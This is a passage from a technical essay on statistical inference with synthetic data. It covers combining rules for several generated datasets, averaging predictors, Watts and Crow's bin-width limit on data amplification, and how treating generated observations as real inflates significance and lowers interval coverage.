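T is a difference between two estimates, so it can be negative, although a variance cannot. *Data fusion for predicting long-term program impacts* (2022) mentions this problem and the rule's poor performance in small samples. In the ages example, T is negative about 20 percent of the time with five datasets and about 9 percent with ten. Larger datasets make this less frequent because they reduce the noise to be subtracted. With five datasets of 500 ages each, still based on 100 real ones, T is negative about 3 percent of the time.

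The rule fails more seriously when all the datasets come from one fitted model. Then b contains only generation noise and is about equal to v, so T averages v/K. With ten datasets, the estimated variance averages 0.1 when the true variance is 1.1, and it is negative almost half the time. The analyst therefore has to know how the provider made the data. *Inference With Combining Rules From Multiple Differentially Private Synthetic Datasets* (2024) describes separate estimators for data from one fitted model and from posterior draws. When the generated datasets are the same size as the real one, replacing σ²/n by v in the formulas above gives v(1 + 1/K) for one fitted model and v(1 + 2/K) for posterior draws.

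Those estimators do not use b, so they work with a single dataset and cannot be negative. But they assume that the model has no more error than the usual estimate from n real observations. The networks that Decruyenaere and colleagues trained on simulated patients did not meet this condition.

Deep generators cause trouble for the rule with b as well. Researchers usually create several versions by retraining a network on the same data from different random starts, and nothing guarantees that these versions differ as much as draws from a posterior would. Write R for the variance that comes from the real sample and τ² for the variance among the retrained networks. The true variance of the overall average is

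R + (τ² + v)/K,

but on average the rule gives

τ² + (τ² + v)/K.

The rule uses τ² where it should use R. If R and v are both 1, τ² is 0.25 and K is 10, the true variance is 1.125, but the rule gives 0.375. A nominal 95 percent interval then contains the true value only about 74 percent of the time, even if the networks have no bias and b equals its average. If training is very erratic and τ² is 4 instead, the rule gives three times the true variance. Retraining on bootstrap samples only partly helps, as Jiménez and colleagues found for ensembles.

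Even proper posterior draws do not guarantee a correct interval. *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) notes that the combining rule assumes, among other conditions, that the estimates are approximately normal. The provider's model and the analyst's method must also be compatible. For missing data, *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching* (2026) explains that Rubin's original rule can overestimate or underestimate the variance when the two are incompatible. It also distinguishes between an interval that covers the value the estimates converge to and one that covers the true value. If the model is biased, these values differ, and no rule based on the spread of the estimates can correct the difference.

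### Training predictors on several datasets

Machine-learning researchers often want a good prediction more than an error bar. When the analyst trains a separate predictor on each of K generated datasets and averages the predictions, the expected squared error for a new case is, according to Räisä and Honkela,

(V_draw + V_gen)/K + V_real + (B_gen + B_pred)² + noise.

V_draw is the variance from drawing a finite dataset and training a predictor on it. V_gen is the variance among generators trained on the same real data, and V_real is the variance from the real sample. B_gen and B_pred are the biases of the generator and the predictor, and the noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome.

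The formula assumes that the generators are independent given the real data. If they are correlated, it needs an extra term, (1 − 1/K) times the covariance between their predictions. For exact duplicates, that covariance equals V_draw + V_gen, so averaging has no benefit.

With independent generators, averaging over K datasets achieves 1 − 1/K of the largest possible reduction in error. Two datasets give half of it, ten give 90 percent and a hundred give 99 percent. An analyst can estimate the largest possible reduction by measuring the error on real test data with one dataset and with two, then doubling the difference.

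Räisä and Honkela tested the rule on seven real datasets, generating up to 32 synthetic datasets from each. One task was to predict the logarithm of income for people in California, using data from a 2018 census survey. The table gives the mean squared error for this task when the synthetic data came from synthpop, a program that generates each column from the columns before it. The rule's predictions of this error are based only on the errors for one and two synthetic datasets.

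| Number of datasets | Decision tree, measured | Decision tree, predicted | Ridge regression, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.96 | | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

A decision tree predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to each case. Räisä and Honkela let their trees grow until they fitted every training example exactly, so the predictions varied greatly from one dataset to the next. The predictions of ridge regression, a form of linear regression, varied very little, and averaging barely improved them.

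On a dataset about the age of abalones, a kind of shellfish, averaging over 32 datasets generated by synthpop cut the single tree's error from 9.37 to 4.95. It cut the error of a random forest, which already averages many trees, from 5.76 to 4.85. Switching to a better predictor would therefore have given most of the single tree's improvement without synthetic data.

The results for a diffusion model on the abalone data show a weakness of the two-dataset estimate. A predictor that copies the outcome of the most similar training example had an error of 9.01 with both one and two datasets, which implies that more datasets would not help, but with 16 the error fell to 7.72. Ridge regression also had exactly the same error with one dataset as with two, so the first two datasets were probably duplicates. It would be easy to check for duplicates before estimating the benefit.

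A generator that returns its training data scores perfectly on many measures of generator quality, as it would in the classifier test, so these measures would not reveal such duplicates. Räisä and Honkela point out that averaging over this generator's output has no benefit, whereas averaging over datasets from the true distribution could remove V_draw entirely.

Noise added for privacy can also limit the benefit of averaging. If a provider adds noise once to a summary of the real data and generates every dataset from that summary, all the datasets share the same noise and averaging cannot reduce it. Running the private procedure separately for each dataset avoids this, but each run then needs more noise to give the same overall protection. In one test of separate runs, Räisä and Honkela found that using more than four datasets made little difference for the better predictors.

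### Many datasets or one large one

Using K datasets from one model is equivalent to using a single dataset K times as large for a plain average, but not for many other estimates. Räisä and Honkela compared several synthpop datasets, each the size of the original, with one dataset containing the same total number of rows, up to five times the original. On all four regression tasks, the several datasets did at least as well as the single large one. The large dataset improved results only slightly at best and sometimes increased the error.

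The predictor that copies the most similar example shows why. A larger dataset provides a closer match, but the prediction still depends on one person's outcome, with all its randomness. Averaging five such predictions from separate datasets reduces that randomness.

Splitting the data can also give a worse estimate than pooling it. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by N gives a variance estimate that is, on average, 1 − 1/N times the model's variance. With ten observations per dataset, the estimate is 10 percent too low on average, and averaging over a hundred datasets does not reduce this bias. Pooling the same thousand observations reduces it to 0.1 percent.

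### Unstable methods

Averaging a method's answers over many generated datasets can give a better result than applying the method to the real data. This happens when the method is unstable, meaning that a small change in the data can change its answer abruptly.

Suppose an analyst with 100 real ages wants to know whether the true mean is above 50, and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. The true mean is 51, so the correct answer is 1. The average of the real ages has a standard error of 1 year and falls below 50 in about 16 percent of studies, so the mean squared error of the recorded answer is about 0.16.

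Suppose the analyst fits a normal distribution, generates many datasets of 100 ages, answers the question for each and averages the answers. If the real average is 49.8, about 42 percent of the generated datasets have an average above 50, so the result is 0.42 instead of 0. Over repeated studies, the mean squared error is about 0.11. With one very large generated dataset, the error would stay at 0.16, because that dataset's average would fall on the same side of 50 as the real average.

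The gain depends on how close the true mean is to the cutoff. If the true mean is 52, both methods have a mean squared error of about 0.023. As in the interval example, a table of the normal distribution would work as well as the generated data.

A decision tree contains many such cutoffs, and slightly different data can move any of them. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, reduces the resulting variance by training a predictor on each of many bootstrap samples and averaging the predictions. Random forests build on this idea. Räisä and Honkela treat the bootstrap as a very simple generator, so their formula and their 1 − 1/K rule apply to bagging too. A stable method such as linear regression has little of this variance to remove, so refitting mostly adds computation.

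### A floor under an averaged estimate

Averaging can also reduce the noise of an inefficient estimator, down to a floor. Watts and Crow (2024), in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, give a formula for this when estimating the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Their estimator uses the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour.

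They sort the data into histogram bins and make each copy by moving every point to a random position within its bin. The bin counts are thus exact duplicates, while the positions are new. For a normal distribution with n observations and K copies, they give the variance of the averaged estimate as

(1/n)(6.44/K + 1/2).

With 2,000 observations and one copy, the standard error is 0.059 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). It falls to 0.021 with 16 copies and 0.017 with 100, but it cannot fall below 0.016 because the second term does not depend on K, the number of copies. By the same formula, 16 times as many independent observations would give a standard error of 0.015 with only one copy.

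The first term is large partly because distances to a single neighbour are very noisy. The calculation uses three entropy estimates, each with a variance of (0.5 + 1.645)/n, where the 1.645 comes from using one neighbour. With four neighbours, the 1.645 drops to 0.284, which would lower the standard error for a single copy from 0.059 to 0.038. A less noisy estimator would therefore provide some of the benefit of averaging.

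The formula does not account for bias. The copies never extend beyond the range of the original data, and Watts and Crow attribute a small remaining divergence in their simulations to poorly modelled tails.

They also checked whether the copies behave like independent data. They made 45 randomised copies of 2,000 values from a skewed distribution, or 90,000 values, and compared the bin counts with the true curve. Their measure of misfit should be close to 1 for independent counts. It was 1.12 for 90,000 independently simulated values and 14.4 for the copies. Transforming the data to a normal distribution before copying them improved the tails, but the misfit was still 5.4. If a bin in the original data has 10 percent too many points by chance, it has about 10 percent too many in all 45 copies, whereas most of the excess would have averaged out in independent data.

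Watts and Crow attribute the second term of the formula, and hence the floor, to the finite width of the bins.

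## The limit set by histogram bin width

Watts and Crow also used the width of histogram bins to derive a limit on how far any method can enlarge a dataset. Their formula allows at most n^(3/2) generated observations from n real ones, or about 89,000 when n = 2,000. But the formula concerns how much detail a sample can show, so a generated sample within the limit can still give an estimate no more accurate than one from the real data.

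### Narrow bins and wide bins

A histogram estimates the height of a density in each bin by dividing the bin's share of the observations by its width, Δ. Suppose an analyst has 2,000 observations from a standard normal distribution. A bin 0.01 wide at the peak will hold about 8 of them, and chance typically shifts its height by 35 percent. A bin from −1 to 1 will hold about 1,365, with a chance error of only 1.5 percent. But this wide bin has a single height of 0.34, while the true density rises from 0.24 at the edges to 0.40 in the middle.

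Narrow bins therefore have a high variance and wide bins a large bias. Over the whole axis, the average squared error adds up to approximately

1/(nΔ) + RΔ²/12,

where R is the integral of the squared slope of the density. The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. In 1979 the statistician David Scott showed that the sum is smallest when

Δ = (6/R)^(1/3) n^(−1/3).

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best bin width for n observations is 3.49σ/n^(1/3), or 0.28σ for the 2,000 observations. Because n enters as a cube root, halving the best width takes eight times as much data.

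### The entropy of a histogram

Watts and Crow (2022), in *The Shannon Entropy of a Histogram*, describe bin width in terms of entropy. If p_j is the share of the observations in bin j, the entropy of the histogram is

H = −Σ p_j log p_j.

When k bins are equally full, H is log k. In general, exp(H) is an effective number of bins, and nearly empty bins add very little to it.

When the bins are fairly narrow, H is approximately h − log Δ, where h is the differential entropy, the integral of −f(x) log f(x) for a density f. The quantity exp(h) measures the distribution's spread, and equals the full length of a uniform distribution and 4.13σ for a normal one. The effective number of bins is about this spread divided by the bin width.

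The 2022 paper then sets

H = (log n)/M, or equivalently Δ = exp(h)/n^(1/M).

With n observations, there are n effective bins at M = 1, √n at M = 2 (with √n observations in each), and n^(1/3) at M = 3. The limit on amplification comes from the values of M that Watts and Crow consider acceptable, since every histogram satisfies the equation for some M.

Watts and Crow recommend keeping M between 2 and 3. Below 2, chance leaves some bins empty and others too full. Above 3, the bins are wider than Scott's n^(−1/3) rule would make them in a large sample, and they start to hide the shape of the distribution. In one example, they simulated 10,000 values from a skewed distribution and fitted its known curve to histograms of different widths. The chi-squared per degree of freedom, a measure of misfit that should be close to 1, was 0.94 at M = 2, 1.31 at M = 2.6, 1.83 at M = 4 and 13.5 at M = 6.

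Software defaults can fall outside this range. For a set of 7,202 incomes, the default setting of the statistics package S-Plus corresponded to an M of 5.6. Scott's rule gave 2.8, and a more elaborate method gave 2.4.

### From bin width to a limit on N

The derivation starts with the narrowest recommended bins, at M = 2, which have width exp(h)/√n for n real observations. Watts and Crow assume that a generator trained on these observations learns nothing about the distribution at scales below this width. Under this assumption, generating more data increases the sample count but leaves the resolution unchanged.

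For N generated observations, the same bin width corresponds to a larger M:

exp(h)/N^(1/M) = exp(h)/n^(1/2), so M = 2 log N / log n.

Keeping M at or below 3 requires

log N / log n ≤ 3/2.

N can therefore be at most n^(3/2), and the ratio N/n at most √n. For n = 2,000 the largest ratio is about 45.

Under Scott's rule, the bin width for a real sample of size N shrinks as N^(−1/3). When N reaches n^(3/2), the width shrinks as n^(−1/2), the same rate as the training bins. A larger real sample would allow narrower bins and show finer detail, which the generated sample does not contain.

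For example, suppose the true density is a standard normal with a ripple 3 percent high that repeats every 0.046 units. With 2,000 real observations, the bins at M = 2 are 0.092 wide, so each covers two full ripples. An analyst who knew the spacing would find the ripple at more than six standard errors in 90,000 real observations, but at less than one in the original 2,000. Spreading copies of those 2,000 evenly within the bins removes the ripple, and generating more copies cannot restore it.

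### Tests with copied data

Watts and Crow tested the limit with their copying algorithm, which moves each observation to a random position within its bin. They enlarged a sample of 2,000 by different amounts and compared the copies with an independent real sample of the same size. For a normal distribution, the estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two began to rise when M reached about 3, as the limit predicts.

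It rose earlier for a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable is normally distributed. This distribution has a tall peak and a long tail, and no single bin width suits both. Watts and Crow had found in 2022 that a histogram of 500 log-normal values at M = 2 needed 96 bins, of which 45 were empty. After a logarithmic transformation, 30 bins were enough. The same transformation improved the copies.

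The copies all come from the same histogram, so they follow the same distribution whether there are 4,000 of them or 400,000. The divergence rises beyond the limit because having more copies makes it easier to detect how that distribution differs from the true one, not because the copies get worse.

A test of the bin counts detects the difference much sooner. Collecting K times as much real data multiplies the variance of each count by K, but copying the data K times multiplies it by K². In well-filled bins, the chi-squared per degree of freedom of the copies should therefore be about K. Doubling the data by copying raises it to about 2, whereas for real data in 60 such bins it would rarely exceed 1.5. Axelrod and colleagues' limit for k categories, about n/√k extra points, likewise allows only a few hundred points to be added to 2,000 observations in 60 bins.

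This explains why the 90,000 log-normal copies fit poorly, with a chi-squared per degree of freedom of 14.4, compared with 1.12 for real draws. Watts and Crow describe the excess error in each bin as a factor of √45, or 6.7. Chi-squared uses the squared error, so with 45 copies of each original value, the expected result in well-filled bins is 45. The measured value was lower at least partly because three quarters of the 400 bins lay above 10, where only about 21 of the original 2,000 values would fall. When Watts and Crow left out everything above 20, the chi-squared per degree of freedom for the transformed copies rose from 5.4 to 8.6.

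The copies do not improve an estimate made from the bin counts. Each bin holds the same share of the observations after 45 copies as before, so the amplification factor G for that share is exactly 1, even though N is at the limit.

Copies can improve estimates at a finer scale. Suppose the algorithm uses 45 bins of equal probability and the density is nearly flat within each. The histogram then has 44 free parameters, and the earlier formula for G gives (k − 1)/44 when the analyst measures the error with k finer bins. With 450 bins, G is about 10. To reach 45, it needs about 2,000 bins, which leaves an average of one real observation per bin. The generated data are then worth n^(3/2) real observations, but only when compared with a 2,000-bin histogram that is almost pure noise.

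### Amplifying the data again

An analyst who has enlarged a sample of 2,000 to 89,000 might hope to train a model on the result and enlarge it again. Watts and Crow tried this with 500 values from a normal distribution. They took four copies of each value to get 2,000, then used these as the starting data for a second round.

The resolution still depends on the original 500 values, so the limit on the final sample size is 500^(3/2), or about 11,200. The first round produced 2,000 copies, so the sample can grow by a further factor of only 5.6. An analyst who mistook those copies for real data would calculate a limit of about 89,000, eight times too high.

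In the simulation, the divergence of the twice-amplified data began to rise when the second round reached an M of about 2.5, close to the predicted 2.45. For 2,000 real values, the rise had begun at about 3. Even below 2.5, the divergence was larger than for the 2,000 real values because the original 500 values represented the tails less well.

The second round goes wrong because its bins are narrower than those of the first. For 500 normal observations at M = 2, the first round uses bins 0.185 wide and scatters the copies at random within them. The recommended width for 2,000 observations is 0.092, so the second round splits each original bin in two. It then reproduces any difference between the halves as part of the distribution, although much of that difference comes from the random numbers used in the first round.

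The same problem arises without bins. In the example of the patients' ages, if an analyst fits a second normal distribution to N ages generated from the first, the average of even an unlimited sample from the second model has variance σ²(1/n + 1/N). The σ²/n term is the error inherited from the first model, and the σ²/N term is the noise from generating the N ages, which further sampling from the second model can't remove. With the smoothed bootstrap, a second round also repeats the smoothing, so the variance of the data grows by 2h² instead of h². Watts and Crow advise against training on amplified data.

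### The choice of M

The limit of √n depends on M starting at 2 and stopping at 3. If the training bins correspond to another value M₀, the same derivation gives N ≤ n^(3/M₀). The table shows the effect for 2,000 observations from a standard normal distribution.

| Starting value, M₀ | Effective number of bins | Bin width | Largest N/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 159 | 0.026 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.092 | 45 |
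| 2.5 | 21 | 0.20 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.33 | 1 |

Starting at M = 2 is hard to justify for a smooth distribution. The large-sample rule gives M = 3 for both the real and the generated data, so it allows no enlargement. The factor of 45 arises because the derivation uses the narrowest acceptable bins for the training data and the widest for the generated data.

The narrow bins are also noisy. With 2,000 normal observations, the histogram's total squared error at M = 2 is about twice that at the best width. Watts and Crow report that their measure of error at M = 2 is within a few percent of its minimum, but that percentage is relative to the very large drop in error between M = 1 and M = 2.

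An M of 2 does have a theoretical basis for some distributions. According to an analysis by Hideaki Shimazaki and Shigeru Shinomoto, which the 2022 paper discusses, the best bin width shrinks as n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−1/3) if the density has a sudden jump. But the same rate then applies to the generated sample, so again there is no gap between the two.

Real data can favour even narrower bins. For a set of 1,266 galaxy redshifts with several narrow peaks, the estimated error was lowest at M = 1.5, with 241 bins. Watts and Crow preferred M = 2, with 74 bins, because the finer histogram was too noisy. If they had started the derivation at M = 1.5, they could have enlarged the data by a factor of 1,266.

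The upper value of 3 applies to a single variable. For a smooth density in d dimensions, the best number of bins grows as n^(d/(d + 2)), so M is (d + 2)/d, which is 2 for two variables and 1.4 for five. Watts and Crow present their limit as independent of the number of dimensions, but the published results they cite in support mostly concern one variable at a time.

### Resolution without bins

Watts and Crow consider it reasonable to assume that a neural network cannot learn any detail finer than the width exp(h)/√n, even though it does not sort its training data into bins. They do not prove this.

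A simple counterexample is a uniform distribution that starts at zero and has an unknown upper end. With 2,000 observations, each bin at M = 2 covers 1/45 of the range, but the largest observation is on average about 1/2,000 of the range below the upper end. An analyst who knows the distribution is uniform can therefore estimate the upper end with a typical error far smaller than the bin width.

Conversely, a method can blur the data more than the histogram does and still describe the distribution better. For 2,000 normal observations, the best kernel density estimate spreads each one with a standard deviation of about 0.23, more than twice the bin width at M = 2. By the usual large-sample formulas, this estimate is as accurate as the best histogram of about 13,000 real observations. It is more accurate because it assumes that the density is smooth, whereas a histogram has a step at every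 bin edge.

### Generated and equivalent numbers

Watts and Crow also compared their limit with published results for neural networks, but used a different quantity for each comparison. For the particle showers that Bieringer and colleagues generated, they used the equivalent number of real observations. A training set of 1,000 and an equivalent sample size of 50,000 give an M of 3.13, slightly above the limit. For the networks of Butter and colleagues, they used the number of generated samples at which the error stopped falling. With 100 training points and ten bins, this was about 1,000, which gives an M of 3.

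The next table shows M calculated both ways. For the networks of Butter and colleagues, N is roughly the number of points needed for the error to level off. For the showers, N is the number generated.

| Experiment | n | N | M from N | n_equiv | M from n_equiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humps, 10 bins | 100 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 150 | 2.2 |
| Two humps, 50 bins | 100 | up to 10,000 | up to 4.0 | 500 | 2.7 |
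| Five-dimensional shell, 7,776 bins | 500 | over 100,000 | over 3.7 | 12,500 | 3.0 |
| Particle showers, fine bins | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 4.0 | 50,000 | 3.1 |

Neither column supports a fixed limit of 3. Most of the experiments exceeded 3 if M describes the number generated. If M describes the equivalent number, the first two were well below 3 and the last two were near or slightly above it. The result also depends on the bins used for the comparison. With only a few bins, the million showers were equivalent to about 1,000 real ones for most quantities, so M was 2, compared with 3.1 for the same networks with fine bins.

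A simpler explanation is that the error levels off once the generated observations are worth nearly as many real ones as the network is. With ten bins, the two-hump network was worth about 150 real observations, and 1,000 generated ones are already worth 130, so generating more can hardly help. With 50 bins, the network was worth about 500, but the first 1,000 generated observations are worth only 333, so the error keeps falling for longer. Watts and Crow plotted the results for ten bins only, where the levelling off happens to coincide with their limit.

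They also cite an amplification factor of ten for the two-hump experiment as evidence for M = 3, but that factor came from the five-parameter fit with 50 bins. The network's factor was only about five.

### Inductive bias and the limit

A model with a strong and correct inductive bias can easily exceed the limit. In the interval example, a normal distribution fitted to 1,000 observations was worth 70,000 observations, which corresponds to an M of 3.23, while the limit would allow at most 32,000. When the comparison uses 5,000 bins, the five-parameter fit to 100 points from the two-humped distribution has a G of about 1,000, a hundred times the limit of 10.

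Diefenbacher and colleagues discuss the limit in their 2026 review, a year after the paper appeared in *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*. They interpret it as applying "in the absence of inductive biases". They also replace the number of generated observations in the formula with n_equiv, so that it limits how much the generated data are worth instead of how many observations an analyst should generate. Amplification, they write, reduces the number of usable bins and therefore makes the resolution coarser.

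This reading accounts for the interval example, but it overstates G for a model without any inductive bias, where G is only 1, as with the bootstrap. Bahl and colleagues likewise write that, from a purely frequentist point of view, amplification requires additional assumptions. The copying algorithm assumes that the density is flat within each bin. Without that assumption, nothing would justify moving a value from one side of a bin to the other. The limit therefore applies to a method that assumes a weak form of smoothness, and a different assumption leads to a different limit.

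A network's assumption must hold at scales that the training data cannot resolve. Physicists can sometimes check this against theory. Bahl, Plehn and Revelli call amplification an extrapolation in resolution and point out that the probabilities of particle collisions contain no structure finer than certain peaks of known width. Below that scale, it is safe to assume a smooth curve, however few events there are.

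Their network for Z bosons produced with one gluon made use of this. A training set of 10,000 events reliably covered sideways momenta only up to about 200 gigaelectronvolts, but the network's predictions followed the true curve up to about 1,000. A histogram of the same events would have been empty over much of that range. The very large amplification factors in this study do not directly test Watts and Crow's limit, because the factors are calculated using only the training events in a narrow range.

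## Statistical significance and bias from the model

Watts and Crow accept that amplified data show no finer detail than the training data, but add that "the increase in sample size can still improve statistical significance". This depends on how the analyst calculates the uncertainty. Textbook formulas treat every observation as new evidence, even though a generator can produce as many observations as the analyst wants.

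### P-values and coverage

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from a stated hypothesis as the observed one, if that hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A 95 percent confidence interval contains all the values that a test at this threshold would not reject. It should contain the true value in 95 percent of studies, a rate called its coverage. In the other 5 percent, the interval misses the true value and a test of that value gives a false positive.

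These figures are correct only if the observations are independent draws from the true distribution. A naive analysis treats generated observations as such draws. In the example with 100 real patients' ages and a standard deviation of 10 years, the naive standard error of the average of N generated ages is 10/√N, but the actual standard error is 10√(1/100 + 1/N).

| Generated ages, N | Naive standard error | Actual standard error | Coverage of a "95 percent" interval | False positives |
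|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 83% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 45% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.005 | 15% | 85% |

The model in this example has the right form, so coverage falls short only because the naive interval ignores the error inherited from the real data. That interval extends 1.96/√(1 + N/n) actual standard errors to each side, so its coverage depends only on the ratio of N to n. A million ages generated from 10,000 real ones also give 15 percent coverage.

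Suppose the true mean age is 50 and the 100 real ages happen to average 51, an ordinary chance error. Testing whether the mean is 50 with the real ages gives a p-value of 0.32. If 10,000 generated ages also average 51, the same test gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³ when it treats them as real data.

The naive formula assigns the 10,000 generated ages 100 units of Fisher information about the mean, but they contain only 0.99. Dale and colleagues prove that they cannot contain more than the real sample, which has 1 unit. An analyst who knows n can correct the naive standard error by multiplying it by √(1 + N/n), and the combining rules for several datasets serve the same purpose. Both corrections assume that the model is unbiased.

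### A model with the wrong width

In the interval example, the analyst fits a normal distribution with its standard deviation fixed at 1 and estimates the probability of a value between 0 and 0.5. If the true standard deviation is 1.1, the true probability is 0.175, but the fitted model gives about 0.191, even when its mean is exactly right. Neither a larger N nor more real data removes this bias of 0.016.

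The share of real observations in the interval has no bias, and its variance is 0.145/n. With an unlimited generated sample, the mean squared error is approximately

0.016² + 0.0027/n,

where the second term comes from the error in the fitted mean. The amplification factor G is the ratio of the two.

| Real observations, n | Typical error, real data | Typical error, unlimited generated data | G |
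|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.017 | about 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.055 |

Generated data improve the estimate when there are fewer than roughly 540 real observations and worsen it when there are more. Even an unlimited generated sample is equivalent to only about 550 real observations, no matter how many the analyst used to fit the model. With the correct width, G was 70 at every sample size.

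With too few generated observations, generation noise hides the bias. Suppose the fitted mean is exactly right and the analyst tests the estimate against the true probability, 0.175, using the naive formula. With 1,000 generated observations, the estimate will typically be about 1.3 standard errors too high, which gives a p-value of 0.19. With 10,000, it will be about 4 standard errors too high, which gives a p-value of 0.00004. With 100,000, the p-value is around 10⁻³⁸. The average error is the same in all three cases, but larger samples make the wrong estimate look more certain.

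Multiplying the standard error by √(1 + N/n) does not solve this. With a very large generated sample and 1,000 real observations, the corrected interval extends 0.024 to each side, which happens to be wide enough to contain the true value almost every time despite the bias. With 10,000 real observations, it extends only 0.008 and almost never contains the true value. In this example, collecting more real data makes an overcautious interval nearly always wrong, and the change comes at about 2,300 real observations.

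An analyst who has the real data could often discover the problem. With 1,000 real observations, their standard deviation would typically be four standard errors above 1. With 100, it would typically be only 1.3 standard errors above 1, so the model's wrong standard deviation is hard to notice, but generated data still helps at that sample size. An analyst who has only the generated data cannot detect the problem at any sample size, because the generated values do have a standard deviation of 1.

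### The claim that a larger sample improves significance

Watts and Crow are right in the sense that a larger generated sample removes generation noise. Suppose a generated average is 3 years above the hypothesised mean and the analyst uses the correct standard error. The p-value is 0.034 with 100 generated ages and 0.003 with 10,000. The 100 real ages would also give 0.003 if their average were 3 years above the hypothesised mean, so in this case generating more data restores the significance of the real data but cannot exceed it.

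Particle physicists benefit in the same way when they compare recorded collisions with a simulated prediction. Noise in the prediction can hide a real discrepancy, and generating more events reduces that noise. Physicists still have to include the model's error in the prediction's uncertainty.

Watts and Crow support their statement with their averaged estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The statement is true only of the noise above that estimate's floor, and adding copies cannot lower the floor.

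Generated observations do not add evidence about the world. Suppose physicists expect 100 events in a bin and record 120, an excess of two standard errors. If they use 45 copies of the data, they will have 5,400 events where they expect 4,500. The naive formula now gives an excess of 13 standard errors, above the five that particle physicists usually require for a discovery, even though nobody has recorded another collision.

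Watts and Crow's fit to their own 90,000 log-normal copies has the same fault. Its chi-squared per degree of freedom is 14.4, which in a standard test would be overwhelming evidence against the curve, even though the original values came from that curve. They acknowledge the excess error in the bins but do not say what it implies for significance.

### False positives in generated tables

Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) measured how often naive tests give wrong results for tables of patient data in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*. They simulated patients, recording each one's age, disease stage, biomarker, therapy and whether they died. For each of five sample sizes from 50 to 5,000, they drew 200 samples, trained several generators on each sample and generated as many patients as the sample contained.

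The formula predicts that the naive standard error will be 29 percent too small when N equals n, and the statistical generators roughly matched this. For the average age, the naive standard error from synthpop was 40 percent too small with 50 patients and 27 percent too small with 5,000. Multiplying the standard error by √2 brought the false positive rate close to the intended 5 percent, but made real differences harder to detect, especially in small samples.

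The correction was not enough for the deep networks. With CTGAN, the naive standard error of the average age was 46 percent too small for 50 patients and 79 percent too small for 5,000. If the estimates were centred on the truth, the false-positive rates would be about 29 and 68 percent, so a larger study would be more likely to produce a false finding.

This happened because CTGAN's errors shrank too slowly as the training sample size, n, grew. Decruyenaere and colleagues fitted a curve n^(−a) to the standard errors. For real data, a should be 0.5, so the standard error should fall tenfold between 50 and 5,000 patients.

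| Estimate | a, real data | a, CTGAN | Reduction in CTGAN's standard error from n = 50 to n = 5,000, on the fitted curve | Naive standard error at n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 0.49 | 0.40 | 6.3-fold | 79% too small |
| Average biomarker | 0.48 | 0.34 | 4.8-fold | 76% too small |
| Share receiving therapy | 0.50 | 0.19 | 2.4-fold | 57% too small |

CTGAN also almost erased the relationship between age and death, giving an effect 96 percent too small with 50 patients and 98 percent too small with 5,000. No correction to the standard error would reveal this bias. The naive standard error was within 10 percent of the correct value at both sizes, so an analyst would have obtained a reasonable-looking interval around an effect close to zero.

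Decruyenaere and colleagues suggest that their tuning may have contributed to the bias. They chose the network's settings by how well it reproduced each variable separately, which does not measure whether it preserved relationships between variables. Some statistical generators had large biases too. A Bayesian network that sorted ages into categories understated the same effect by 42 percent with 50 patients and 58 percent with 5,000. Synthpop did better, partly because the researchers gave it information the deep networks lacked about which variables depended on which.

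A test on real records gave similar results. The researchers treated 45,222 people from a census dataset as the whole population, drew 200 samples of 5,000, and generated a synthetic dataset of the same size from each.

| Estimate | Real data | Synthpop, naive | Synthpop, corrected | CTGAN, naive | CTGAN, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 95.5% | 83.5% | 95% | 12% | 13% |
| Effect of age on income | 98% | 70.5% | 87% | 59% | 77% |

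The table shows the coverage of nominal 95 percent intervals. Synthpop's 83.5 percent for the average age is almost exactly the 83 percent that theory predicts, because it generated ages by resampling the real ones, and so its only extra error was the one the correction allows for. CTGAN's estimates of the average age were only 1.6 percent too low on average, but they varied so much between samples that the naive standard error was about 16 times too small, and the correction, which multiplies it by 1.41, made almost no difference.

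CTGAN ran with default settings on the census data, so tuning it or using a newer network might give better results. Decruyenaere and colleagues did not test diffusion models or language models, but they expect the same problem because those models are also trained to optimise a single overall criterion.

### Why a network's error can shrink slowly

A normal distribution fitted to 100 ages has exactly the same average as those ages, but a deep network does not have to match the average of its training data. Write A for the average of the real data, T for the true mean and F for the mean of the trained network. Then

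F − T = (A − T) + (F − A).

The first difference is the ordinary sampling error, which falls as 1/√n. The second is the gap between the network's average and the average of its training data, which is not guaranteed to fall as fast. Training balances bias against variance for the whole distribution, and the best balance for the distribution is generally not the best one for a particular average. The same problem arises in choosing the bandwidth for a smoothed bootstrap.

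Suppose the network's own error is typically 1 year with 100 real ages and shrinks only as n^(−1/4). With 10,000 real ages, the sampling error falls from 1 year to 0.1, but the network's error falls only to 0.32. If the two errors are independent, the combined error falls from 1.41 to 0.33 years, about a fourfold reduction instead of tenfold. When N equals n, the same increase in real ages lowers the coverage of the naive interval from 74 percent to 43 percent.

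Decruyenaere and colleagues (2024) derive a similar decomposition for other estimates, such as regression coefficients. Some additional error terms become negligible if the network's error in learning the relevant features of the distribution shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), but they say that nobody knows whether deep networks meet this condition. They also show how the holder of the real data can remove the term corresponding to F − A.

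### Filling up clinical trials with generated patients

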